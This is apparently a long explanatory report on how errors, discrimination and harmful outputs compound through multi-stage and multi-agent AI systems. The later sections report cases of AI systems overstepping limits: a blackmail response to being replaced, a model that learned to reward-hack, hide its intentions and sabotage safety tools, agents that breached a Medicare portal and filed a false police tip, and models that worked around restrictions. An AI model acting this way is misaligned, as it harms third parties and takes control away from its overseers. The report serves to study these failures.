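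Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, and then a majority is simply wrong together. Ferreira compares this with averaging the readings of many voltmeters from one factory, which removes random noise but leaves any fault in their calibration. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, then N copies are worth only

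N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, three copies are worth 2.1, ten are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of copies is ever worth more than five. (The same problem affects safety filters that share a weakness.) The road-scan engineer's check has this limit too, since his model and his labellers can be wrong about the same lane markings for the same reason.

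In Ferreira's experiments, adding copies helped only when their errors weren't too closely correlated. Letting the copies debate, or revise one another's work in sequence, did no better than a plain vote with the same amount of computation. He used very small models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters), so the results on debate may not carry over to larger ones. Voting did somewhat better than the formula predicts on open questions, where wrong votes are split among different answers and the correct answer can win without a majority. This advantage doesn't apply to a yes-or-no decision about an applicant, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

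### Inherited errors in AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model works through many steps by itself, reading files or running programs and using the results in later steps. When an agent gets a step wrong, the cause may be that step or an earlier one, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Dude, Where's My State?* by building artificial tasks in which they knew what every step depended on. In one task, each step adds a new number to two earlier results, and the researchers control how many earlier results the agent can still see.

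They counted three types of error: the agent miscalculates, lacks a result it needs, or calculates correctly from an earlier result that is wrong. In one run of 64 steps, 19 errors came from missing results and 26 were inherited from earlier steps. The agent got 45 of the 64 answers wrong without making any arithmetic mistakes, so testing its ability to add would not have revealed anything to improve.

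The researchers also tested whether the missing information caused the errors. In a related task of storing and recalling values, they gave four models back the exact result that was missing, and accuracy on the affected steps rose from 11.3% to 100%. When they added an irrelevant value of the same length instead, accuracy was 0%. This is strong evidence because it rules out the longer prompt as the reason for the improvement. The damage also depended on the task. When a step required finding the larger of two numbers, agents were right 64% of the time even with one number missing, since the missing number often doesn't change the answer.

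The evidence is less clear outside the laboratory. Mehrotra and colleagues examined 3,592 attempts by agents at real software tasks. Attempts that demanded more memory failed more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the tasks' length and difficulty. Missing information can start a run of errors, but nobody has shown what share of real failures begins that way. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose coding agent began to respond strangely because something had corrupted its stored memory. The agent recovered after the memory was cleared and the code reloaded. Because the fault arose while the agent was working, checking the original data could not have revealed it.

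Inherited errors are hard to catch because each later step can be sensible on its own. Suppose an agent retrieves a document with the wrong founding date for a company and then calculates the company's age from it. Someone who compares the calculation with the document will find no mistake. In *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, Mishra (2026) makes this argument about systems that retrieve documents and reason from them in several stages. Mishra proposes checks that compare each stage with the original evidence and follow the meaning across stages. In Mishra's tests, these checks reduced error propagation by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for checks on the final answer alone.

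The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the measure is imprecise. Mishra counts an error as propagated when errors appear at two neighbouring stages, and acknowledges that this can't distinguish transmission from coincidence. A difficult question might well cause a separate mistake at each stage. The checks also depend on the documents retrieved at the start. Mishra compares three of them to reduce the risk that one bad document causes errors at every later stage, but this won't help if all three contain the same false date.

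How much a disturbance grows or shrinks on its way through a system can be measured directly. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, compared thousands of runs of two conversational systems that businesses use, and calculated for each link between components the average of

difference in the later output ÷ difference in the earlier output.

A link with a ratio above 1 amplifies disturbances, and one with a ratio below 1 absorbs them. The ratios multiply along a path, so if one link triples a difference and the next cuts it to a third, the difference ends up about the same size as it started. In system P, two links amplified disturbances and four absorbed them. In system Q, several links amplified them, one about ninefold, but another cut them to about a third.

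Even in P, disturbances varied widely around the average. On its two amplifying links, most disturbances shrank, but between 12% and 23% grew by more than half, and the worst grew about sevenfold. Some of these grew because a single changed word in a search query brought back different documents. A team that tested such a link only a few times could easily conclude that it was safe. However, the ratios measure differences, which are not necessarily errors. Two answers can differ in wording and both be right, or match exactly and both be wrong. The ratios are most useful for deciding where to add a check, and the obvious place is just before a link that sometimes amplifies disturbances a great deal.

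### Whether better models remove the problem

The best models now make very few mistakes on easy questions, so they have few to pass on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

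If the 16 answers were independent, as the chain formula assumes, they would all be right only about 60% of the time at the five models' average accuracy. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Failures hardly cluster across variants, though. Gemini 4 Carbon got whole groups right 80.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four variants had been independent. So a model that always fails on one picture will usually succeed on a very similar one, and a developer who tests one version of a task learns rather little about similar versions.

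These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at simple work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Most of the wrong answers (73%) were visual errors, which matter less to a tool that reads text. People also made mistakes, answering the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time. The models are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the 16-answer measure, and its successor failed less than half as often.

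Different models tended to fail on the same variant of a question. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, although the models came from three companies and the other variants caused little trouble. It is still worth using one company's model to check another's, but their errors are less independent than one might expect.

Errors also travel further when they look like correct answers. If a model declines to answer, the next step can stop or ask a person, whereas a confident guess is passed on. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the factual questions it doesn't answer correctly. It reported in September that this rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. That is a large improvement, but the model still gave wrong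 answers to about half of these questions.

People also give better models longer jobs. The number of steps by which half of all runs have failed is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, which gives about 14 steps at 5%, 69 at 1% and 690 at 0.1%. If the error rate falls tenfold and people make jobs ten times as long, the same share of jobs will fail as before, and each failure will waste more work.

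Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and these may involve many steps. If each step had a 1% chance of error and no errors were repaired, a 1,000-step job would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Models that finish such jobs must therefore have a far lower error rate or catch their own mistakes. Mistakes are easier to catch in software because a program that doesn't run produces an error message, whereas no such message appears when an applicant is wrongly rejected. Success at long programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that a long chain of judgements about people will be as reliable.

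A more accurate model can lead to more errors if an organisation responds by dropping its checks. Suppose the supermarket chain's old tool got 4% of its scores badly wrong, and a recruiter who read every file caught four-fifths of those, leaving 0.8%. A new model gets only 1% badly wrong. If the chain therefore stops having a recruiter read the files, the share of bad scores left uncorrected rises from 0.8% to 1%.

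## How discrimination compounds

Suppose the supermarket chain hires its shift supervisors in three stages. The tool screens résumés, a recruiter interviews the candidates who remain, and a shop manager watches those who pass the interview work a trial shift. At each stage, 50% of the remaining candidates from group A pass, and 45% of those from group B. If 8,000 people from each group apply, the gap grows as follows.

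| | Group A | Group B | Group B's success rate so far, divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 8,000 | |
| After the résumé screen | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 |
| After the interview | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.81 |
| After the trial shift | 1,000 | 729 | 0.73 |

US employers have long checked such figures against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Each stage here passes with a ratio of 0.9, but the process as a whole fails with a ratio of 0.73. Because the ratios multiply, a process with more stages needs a higher ratio at each stage to pass. Three equal stages each need a ratio of about 0.93 for the whole to reach 0.8, and ten each need about 0.98. An employer that ran ten automated checks, each with a ratio of exactly 0.8, could end up hiring from group B at about 11% of the rate for group A.

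These three gaps don't compound by the strict test. With a gap at only one stage, 900 people from group B would get the job, a loss of 100. Three such losses add up to 300, but the actual loss is 271 because each person can be rejected only once. The combination still matters because the three gaps together cross the four-fifths line, though no single gap does.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The National Law Review notes that their definition of a selection procedure is broad enough to cover AI screening tools. In June, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the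 White House a proposal to withdraw them for its review. The National Law Review reported that a federal agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the statute, which covers practices that disadvantage a group without a sufficient business reason, even if nobody intended it. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the rule and also applies to the ratios that employers report in legally required bias audits.

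### Fair parts and unfair wholes

The ratios multiply exactly only if the employer measures each stage's ratio among the people who reached that stage. Suppliers usually test each product separately on a general pool of applicants, and those results can hide a large disparity. Suppose three products each pass half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the same people pass all three, so half the group gets through. In group B, passing one product is unrelated to passing the others, so only one person in eight gets through. The groups' pass rates are equal in each separate test, yet group B's chance of passing all three is a quarter of group A's.

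*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the formal study of this problem and showed that classifiers that are each fair on their own can form an unfair system. The paper deals mainly with individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances. Suppose two applicants are so alike that their chances at any firm should differ by at most five percentage points. A firm that gives one a 10% chance of an offer and the other a 5% chance stays within that limit. But if both apply to ten such firms, which decide independently, the first has a 65% chance of at least one offer and the second has a 40% chance, a gap of 25 points.

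Components can also interfere with each other when they compete for the same person's attention. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, discusses when an advertising auction among fair bidders is itself fair. Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job advertisement to a man as to a woman. A pram maker, for good commercial reasons, outbids the employer for 40% of the women and 10% of the men. The job advertisement then reaches 90% of the men and 60% of the women. The employer would find nothing wrong if it inspected its own bids.

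The survey contrasts fairness with differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person. Under differential privacy, the privacy losses from several releases combine predictably, so an engineer can set a limit on the total, give each component a share of it, and build the components separately. Common definitions of fairness offer no such general guarantee, so a firm that combines products certified as fair can't assume the whole system is fair.

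Dwork and Ilvento also proved the converse, that seemingly unfair components can form a fair system. For example, one recruiter might pass 60% of group A and 40% of group B, while another does the reverse. If a computer assigns each application to one of them at random, everyone starts with a 50% chance. This may still be unacceptable, since someone from group B who is assigned to the first recruiter faces a biased decision. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to a balanced final result.

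People are also components of an AI system, and they may not use a tool as its designers expect. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) discusses software that flagged high-risk cases for child welfare staff. The software was more accurate than the existing practice, but staff overrode its assessments more often than the evidence justified. Testing the software could not have predicted these overrides, and a fairness test of the software alone would not cover the overridden cases.

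### Whether bias in a base model reaches the product

The software firm in the hiring example builds on a base model, a general model that another company trained. Base models pick up stereotypes from their training text. The bias transfer hypothesis is that these stereotypes remain when a firm adapts the model to a particular task, and lead to discrimination in that task.

Early tests of the hypothesis used small models that classify text. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained hate-speech detectors, which tend to raise false alarms about harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They treated a model for this bias while training it on one collection of posts, then trained it on another without treatment. Their bias score adds up how far the false-alarm rate for each group's name departs from the overall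 rate, so lower is better. For a detector trained on posts from the social network Gab, the earlier treatment lowered the score from 20.0 to 12.2, while treating the finished detector directly lowered it to 4.2.

This comparison overstates the treatment's effect. The same two rounds of training without the treatment gave a score of 14.0, and repeated runs varied by about three points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training. The treatment made a much clearer difference when both rounds used posts from the same collection, lowering the score from 17.7 to 10.0. It didn't help in a task of matching pronouns to people, where the treated model ended up slightly more biased than one that had skipped the first round of training. Attempts to treat several kinds of bias at once gave unstable results.

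Two years later, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reached a more negative conclusion. Reducing stereotypes in a base model before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained the final disparities better. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) found much the same with BERT, a language model from 2018. In one task, the model predicted people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Adding random noise to the base model barely changed the bias of the finished classifier. The share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data predicted that bias better than the base model's stereotypes did.

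Equalising the numbers of men's and women's biographies did not change the bias, because words other than pronouns still indicated gender. Removing the 75 words most closely associated with gendered pronouns reduced it in every occupation.

The title of the 2024 paper overstates its results. The second task was to detect toxic comments, and removing every mention of a group from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models that had not been pre-trained. The pre-trained model still rated the single word "gay" as toxic. Baksi and colleagues suggest that it had learned this from how people use the word online. If so, the bias survived because the fine-tuning data contained nothing to correct it.

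That case is closer to how many firms now work. They often write a prompt instead of fine-tuning, so there may be no large set of task examples to outweigh what the base model has learned. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on prompted models. They found a correlation of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after prompting in a task about whom a pronoun refers to. Prompts meant to reduce the bias did not do so consistently. The comparison by Gao and colleagues described earlier supports the same conclusion, since the racial gap in hiring changed direction when they replaced one OpenAI model with another.

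But a base model that looks unbiased doesn't guarantee an unbiased product either. Karvonen and Marks found that a few ordinary details about an employer in the prompt can be enough to introduce bias. To that extent, the old finding that the final stage matters most still holds. A software firm needs to test its finished product with the prompts its customers will really use, whatever the provider reports about the underlying model.

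### Chains of agents

Some products pass a case through several AI agents in turn, partly in the hope that later agents will correct earlier ones. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested whether they do. They adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, a discrimination test by the AI company Anthropic. Each adapted scenario, such as a visa application or a kidney transplant, has three candidates who differ in age, gender and race but are otherwise in similar circumstances. The first agent divided 100% of probability among the three and explained its choice. Each later agent read the scenario and all the earlier reasoning, then gave its own division. The basic chain had four identical agents, and the researchers ran it with eight models, most of them from 2024.

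They measured bias with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For three options, the formula they print reduces to

G = highest probability − lowest probability.

Equal probabilities score 0, and certainty about one candidate scores 1. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.4, but the paper's worked example gives 0.267 because it divides by k, the number of options, instead of k − 1. This makes scores two-thirds as large as the formula's but doesn't affect whether bias rises or falls along a chain.

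The score rose between the first agent and the last in seven of the eight models. It rose from 0.077 to 0.109 with GPT-4o and from 0.270 to 0.384 with DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 0.149 to 0.119 with Gemini-1.5-pro. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the amplification as consistent. One transcript shows how the increase can happen. Asked about three people whose online accounts faced suspension, the first DeepSeek-R1 agent gave a 100-year-old woman a probability of 0.5. The second gave her 0.6 and the third 0.7, and both repeated the first agent's reasons almost word for word. Bias also grew more when agents saw all the earlier opinions than when they saw only the last one.

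Giving the agents different jobs helped a little. In one version, a "Judger" made the first assessment, an "Analyst" examined it, a "Reflector" reviewed the quality of the reasoning, and a "Summarizer" gave the final answer. The Reflector's score was lower than the Analyst's in six of the eight models. It improved substantially with DeepSeek-V3, from 0.147 to 0.091, but barely changed with Qwen-Max. The Summarizer then raised the score again in all eight. A critical reviewer partway through the process evidently does limited good if a later agent can write a new conclusion.

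The study's main weakness is that it counts any departure from equal probabilities as bias. In the transplant scenario, the candidates are 50, 80 and 90 years old. An agent that favours the 50-year-old may be relying on expected years of life, which many doctors would consider relevant. If later agents become more confident in that reason, the score rises even if they have not become more prejudiced. The prompts also told the agents to take age, race and gender into account, which few employers would do. In the account-suspension scenario, it is unclear whether the agents' first choice is the person to protect or to suspend.

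Li and colleagues report that, across all the scenarios, a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. This pattern is unlikely to be pure chance, but it doesn't show whether the agents' preference for these groups grew along the chain or they only became more certain of their choice. A better test would swap the ages, genders and races among the same three candidates and check whether the chain's choice followed them. A control with no demographic differences would also help, because agents can drift for other reasons. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, simulated 50 agents discussing policy. On three of four topics, the average opinion moved by more than half a point on a five-point scale even when none of the agents had a fixed bias.

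A smaller demonstration in the same study by Li and colleagues is easier to interpret. Three visa applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 received nearly equal probabilities. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt about young people often being responsible for innovation. The first agent gave the 40-year-old a probability of 0.6 and the 90-year-old 0.1, and the next agent raised the 40-year-old's to 0.7. This is only one example, and the added sentence is not neutral about age. Still, many products automatically insert retrieved documents into prompts, and those documents could easily contain a similar general remark.

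### Bias in several agents at once

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of natural preferences by planting the bias themselves. Their agents predicted which Portuguese secondary school students would fail a course. In some runs, the researchers gave one or more agents a hidden instruction to favour female students in borderline cases and not to mention it. They compared the predictions with those of the same system without the instruction. Their measure adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the rate falls by 10 percentage points for female students and rises by 5 for male students, the measure is 0.15.

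The most elaborate system had three agents and one conventional statistical model. An explanation agent summarised patterns in the data, and a prediction agent used the summary to estimate each student's risk. The conventional model, trained on past results, made a separate estimate. The system used the conventional estimate if the two agreed on pass or fail, and otherwise a judge agent decided.

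This design allows a direct comparison between the effect of biasing all three agents and the sum of the effects of biasing each alone, which is the test for compounding. The results for the mathematics course were as follows.

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | Effect of all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
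| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The abstract states that joint bias can exceed the sum but omits that this happened in only two of these five models. In the other three, the effects overlapped. The excess for GPT-5.4 is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, which come from a test set of about 80 students. On data from a Portuguese-language course, the joint effect exceeded the sum for three of the five models, again with wide margins of error. Only the result for Gemini-3 in mathematics is large enough to be clear evidence of compounding.

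The system's design suggests why it happened there. If only the prediction agent is biased, its skewed estimates conflict with the conventional model's, and an unbiased judge can reject them. If only the judge is biased, few cases reach it, and with Gemini-3 the effect was just 0.008. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates disagreements, and the judge, which is meant to catch the agent's bias, resolves them in favour of the same group.

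The conventional model worked well against a single biased agent. In a simpler system without it, biasing the prediction agent had an average effect of 0.205 across the five models. With the conventional model and the judge, the average was 0.054, a reduction of 74%. A check that differs in kind from the system it checks is therefore worth having, as the earlier results on correlated errors suggest. But Wu and colleagues measured only the shift caused by their hidden instruction. If the conventional model had learned a bias from the school's records, that bias would have been present with or without the instruction, so their measure would have missed it.

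### Predictions that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers find more offences in the places they patrol, and those offences enter the records. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. If the police pay it extra attention, they will record more crime there than elsewhere, and software trained on those records will recommend more patrols.

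*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this loop as an urn containing a ball for every recorded offence, red for one district and black for another. Each day the police draw a ball at random and patrol the district of that colour. If they discover an offence, they put the ball back and add another of the same colour.

Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The expected share of red balls stays at 60%, however long the process runs. Chance discoveries may move the actual share up or down, but nothing in the process corrects it towards 50%. The original error persists but doesn't grow on average, so this version of the loop is not self-reinforcing in the strict sense.

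The error does grow if the districts differ. Suppose the black district has half as much crime as the red one, and the urn starts with equal numbers. The black district's proportionate share would be a third of the patrols. But each patrol in the red district adds more records on average, and those records bring it more patrols. By the time the red district's records have grown a thousandfold, the black district's have grown only about 32-fold, and it gets 3% of the patrols. How fast the error grows depends heavily on how much the districts differ. If the black district has nine-tenths as much crime, it still gets about a third of the patrols at the same point, against a proportionate share of 47%. A simpler rule can be much worse. If the police always patrol the district with more recorded crime, the red district gets every patrol as soon as it is ahead, and the black district never adds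 another record.

Osoba and colleagues identify an unfairness in sending more patrols to a high-crime district, even though doing so might seem reasonable. A person's chance of being caught comes to depend on the district. When one of two districts gets 97% of the patrols, someone who commits a minor offence there is about 32 times as likely to meet a police officer as someone who commits the same offence in the other. If the districts differ in their ethnic make-up, ethnic groups that behave alike will have different criminal records.

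Ensign and colleagues also found that correcting the records for how often the police looked stops the loop. One can do this by dividing each discovery by the chance of a patrol in that district. Suppose both districts have an offence to find on half of all days, and the police patrol the first on 80 days out of 100 and the second on 20. They discover 40 offences in the first and 10 in the second. Each discovery in the first district counts as 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and each in the second as 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Both totals come to 50, which correctly shows that the districts have the same rate of offences. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, but in the model they don't remove it without such a correction.

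The mathematics is sound, but it describes a simplified police force. Real officers use their own judgement, and residents report some kinds of crime far more readily than others. The model is good evidence that a reasonable-looking rule can produce a runaway loop, but it is a poor guide to how fast any particular city's records are diverging. To measure that, a police force would need data that doesn't depend on where it patrols, such as a victim survey.

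The supermarket chain has the same difficulty, because it learns how people perform only if it hires them. It could use the same correction. If it put a random 5% of low-scoring applicants through the later stages, the software firm would count each of them as 20 people when it retrained the model. The chain would have to hold some extra interviews and would probably make a few weak hires.

### The same rejection everywhere

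An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly can usually try another. Suppose five employers each accept 20% of qualified applicants from group A and 18% of those from group B. If they decide independently, 67% of group A and 63% of group B receive at least one offer. Group B is still worse off, but the ratio of its rate to group A's rises from 0.90 to 0.94. If all five use the same tool with the same cut-off, each applicant gets the same result from every employer, so only 20% of group A and 18% of group B receive any offer, and the ratio stays at 0.90.

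Economists and computer scientists call the wide use of one system "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can hurt employers too. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate evaluators. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together may hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators. This can happen because, with a shared ranking, the firm that chooses later must take the second person on the list. With its own ranking, it can often still hire its first choice, who may be better than the second choice on a slightly more accurate list.

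This is a theoretical result about the quality of hires, and it doesn't establish how often real applicants are rejected by every employer. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure that. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will reject one good applicant in 1,000. If the real number is 40 in 1,000, the measure is 40.

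In experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Comparing rejection rates by race or sex could therefore miss much of it, because the people whom every system rejects may have nothing in common except an unusual résumé. When systems shared a base model instead, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. This is somewhat reassuring for firms that build different products on one company's model, but the experiments predate today's large models.

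More recent evidence suggests that using different models offers less protection than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a résumé-screening task. On one of the test sets, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Kelly and colleagues found that newer models still share mistakes on variants of simple puzzles.

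A more accurate model affects applicants in two opposite ways. It wrongly rejects fewer good applicants, but those it does wrongly reject are less likely to find an employer whose model disagrees. Which effect matters more depends on how much accuracy improves and how many employers still decide in some other way. An employer can't work this out from its own records, but a supplier with many customers could count the applicants whom all of them rejected, if its contracts and privacy law allow it to link their files. Asking customers to choose different cut-offs would help applicants near the line, but a shared model would still put the same people at the bottom of every list.

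## How harmful outputs arise despite several safeguards

Harmful outputs get through even when several organisations are looking for them, unlike unfair scores, which often get through because nobody was looking. A provider may filter the training text, train the model to refuse some requests, and run a second program that screens the answers. The integrator limits what the product can do, someone at the deployer reads the result, and an engineer may search the logs afterwards.

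The hiring tool revealed that one applicant had spent eight months in psychiatric care. The general model had learned from its training text what the name of a patients' group implies. Suppose the AI company then trained it not to disclose information about people's health, and it passed the company's tests. The software firm then fine-tuned it on old applications, some of which included recruiters' notes about illness, and the model began mentioning illness again. The firm also let the tool email its summaries straight to recruiters, who had no reason to doubt a plain, well-written sentence. The chain found out two months later, when the woman complained.

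### What training leaves in the model

Filtering the training text can't remove every source of harm, because the same knowledge is often useful. A model trained on text without the names of patients' groups can't help anyone find one. Some harmful behaviour also comes from text that few people would think to filter. In one test, a model working for an invented company reads that it will be replaced and finds compromising information about an employee. Anthropic's earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traces this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. It considers the behaviour fully removed from newer models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on the test.

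In July 2026 the same model sent police an invented witness statement about a real murder. A perfect score on a test is good evidence of how a model will behave in similar situations, but filling in a police tip form has little in common with the blackmail plot in the test.

### Why fine-tuning can undo a tested property

A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. The AI company's safety tests apply to one setting of those numbers. The software firm then searches for a new setting, θ, that minimises

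L(θ) = average error on the firm's 40,000 examples.

How the model handles medical information affects L only if the examples involve such information. Many parameter settings predict the managers' ratings about equally well, but some have lost the earlier caution, and nothing in the procedure favours those that kept it. Because the same parameters serve many purposes, a change that improves the ratings can also alter the model's refusals.

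*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. Two models were fine-tuned on an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a seriously harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Llama 2. Mixing safety examples into the new data reduced the damage but didn't fully undo it. Both models are long obsolete, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the cause of the effect doesn't depend on a model's age.

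Betley, Tan and colleagues later found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect nearly vanished when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was equally insecure. The model had apparently learned something about how an assistant behaves as well as how to write code. An integrator who checked only whether each example suited the task could easily miss this.

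A provider's own training can have similar results. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. The researchers had first given it information about ways to cheat on such tasks, so the experiment is evidence that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks it carried out as an agent, which a tester who only chatted with it would have missed.

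The finished product therefore needs testing for safety as much as for bias, but the software firm can repeat the AI company's safety tests only if the AI company shares them.

### From answers to actions

A written answer usually does harm only when a person believes it, repeats it or acts on it. A model connected to email, a browser or a database can act without that person, which removes one chance to stop the harm.

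The false police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up small tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not ban submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

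The model may have done its task correctly according to the letter of its instructions. A list of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard because it allows anything that nobody thought to forbid. An integrator can instead list the sites and actions that an agent may use, which will block some useful work but also mistakes that nobody foresaw.

An OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from another health agency, failed, and turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the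 usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so having several safeguards on those models did not prevent the breach.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of its own recent cases to a related habit it calls "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the Medicare agent well, although that was another company's model. It fits the police tip less well, because there was no restriction on forms to work around. Persistence also weakens safeguards that usually work. If a restriction fails on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it.

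### Layers that fail together

Suppose a provider's filter, an integrator's check and a human reviewer each miss 10% of harmful outputs. In the chain formula one bad step spoils the result, but here every layer must fail before harm gets through. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If all three miss the same cases, 10% gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

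A small shared blind spot is enough to spoil the calculation. Let c be the share of harmful outputs that every layer misses, and m the share of the remainder that each layer misses independently. With n layers, the share that gets through is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ.

Suppose 1% of harmful outputs evade every layer, and each layer independently misses about 9.1% of the rest, so that each layer misses 10% overall. Three layers then let through 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% that would get through if all their failures were independent. A fourth layer reduces this only to 1.01%, and adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%.

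Safeguards share blind spots when they depend on the same assumption. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been instructed to attack, which was supposed to be safe because the test environment was meant to be closed, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected to the internet.

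The models' own judgement might have been a second safeguard. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident so that it gave Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the situation was real. The model then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic judged that the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and would be unlikely to act this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to conduct a cyberattack. The point about ordinary use is reasonable, but the edited test suggests that a model's caution is a weak substitute for a closed environment when the model has been told to attack.

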